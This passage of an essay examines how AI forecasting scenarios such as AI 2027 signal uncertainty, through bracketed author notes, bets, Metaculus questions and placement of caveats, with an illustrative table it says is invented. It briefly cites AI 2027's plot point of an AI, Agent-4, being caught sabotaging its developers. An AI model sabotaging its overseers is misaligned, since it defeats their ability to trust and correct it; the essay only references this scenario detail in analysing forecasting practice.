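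Authors can also put their most important doubts in the story itself. Dean did this with short notes in square brackets, which are hard to miss. After a passage on China's progress in chipmaking machines, he writes that talking to experts had made him expect slower progress, so the story's dates are "closer to my 30th percentile now, no longer 50th". In another note, he says he has changed his mind about how companies will collect data to train robots. In a third, near the end of the slow branch, he quotes Kokotajlo's worry that China's victory could turn out much worse than the story describes.

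A bracket after every doubtful sentence would make a long story unreadable, so authors have to choose which doubts to note. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a way to choose, by distinguishing details that readers should doubt from details that the plot depends on. A note is most useful when a detail is both doubtful and important to the plot, like the discovery of Agent-4's sabotage in *AI 2027*. The text there reads "It gets caught", with the doubt in a footnote. With seven more words, it could read "It gets caught, though it could easily have gone unnoticed."

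### Bets and forecasting questions

A bet makes an author commit to odds on a claim. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited bets on *AI 2027* and confirmed two within weeks. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Even odds make sense for the *AI 2027* team only if it gives the milestone at least a 50% chance by then. Kokotajlo may have thought it was that likely, but Lifland's median was 2030, so the bet was a bad one by his own forecast.

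The other bet is on the scenario as a whole. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 it would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if it is at least as accurate and receives $100 if it isn't. The team therefore breaks even if its chance of winning is

100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11%.

The team member who announced the bet complained that "we're basically giving money away to Jan", which implies that they thought the new scenario had less than an 11% chance of matching the old one. *AI 2027* does not tell readers that this person had so little confidence in it by that standard.

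Most of the bets people offered depended mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team preferred conditional bets, such as one on what would follow *if* an explosion happened in those years. In a typical conditional bet, both sides get their money back if the condition isn't met. Such bets suit a scenario broken into steps, because the odds on each step then represent its conditional probability. They work less well for the last steps, because nobody could collect winnings after human extinction.

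Forecasting questions serve a similar purpose without requiring anyone to bet money, and they let outsiders make the estimates. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, runs a series of questions on the milestones in *AI 2027*. The Foresight Institute arranged questions there for its two scenarios and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them.

Crowd forecasts can correct readers' impressions of which scenarios are extreme. CFG estimated scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, for each of its scenarios. For Take-off, the fastest, it assumed a score of about 1.21 at the end of 2025. That was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so even the fastest scenario matched forecasters' expectations in its first year. CFG mentions this in an appendix, but printing the crowd's forecast beside the event in the story would be more helpful,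 and a website could update it automatically. The crowd can also be wrong. Dean found that Metaculus roughly agreed with his dates for Chinese chipmaking, but he later moved away from those dates after consulting experts.

### What the interruptions cost

Notes, tables and extra stories distract readers from the main story, and a scenario can't inform people if nobody finishes it. Lifland thinks a story makes the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument does, but the AI Futures Project concedes that busy policymakers need a list of main points they can scan.

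Where authors put caveats may therefore matter more than how many they include. For example, 1,000 people might open a scenario whose authors want them to finish it with a fair idea of how likely its events are.

| Version | People who finish | Share of them with a fair idea | Readers with a fair idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| A probability in every paragraph | 80 | 90% | 72 |
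| A total on the first screen and a chain at the end | 290 | 60% | 174 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the most careful version could inform the fewest people. The last version also gives the total to the 710 who leave early. By this reasoning, authors should start with changes that don't interrupt the story, such as an undated title and a figure on the first screen. They could then add a few words of doubt where the plot depends on an unlikely event, and put the chain, the bets and the alternative stories at the end.

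Authors could test this cheaply on a scenario's website by showing half the visitors an overall probability on the first screen. The site could later ask all visitors how likely they think the story is and how likely they believe the authors think it is. If 1% of a million visitors answered, each version would have about 5,000 responses, enough to detect a difference of roughly three percentage points in the share who overestimated the authors' confidence. The site could also record how many people in each group kept reading.
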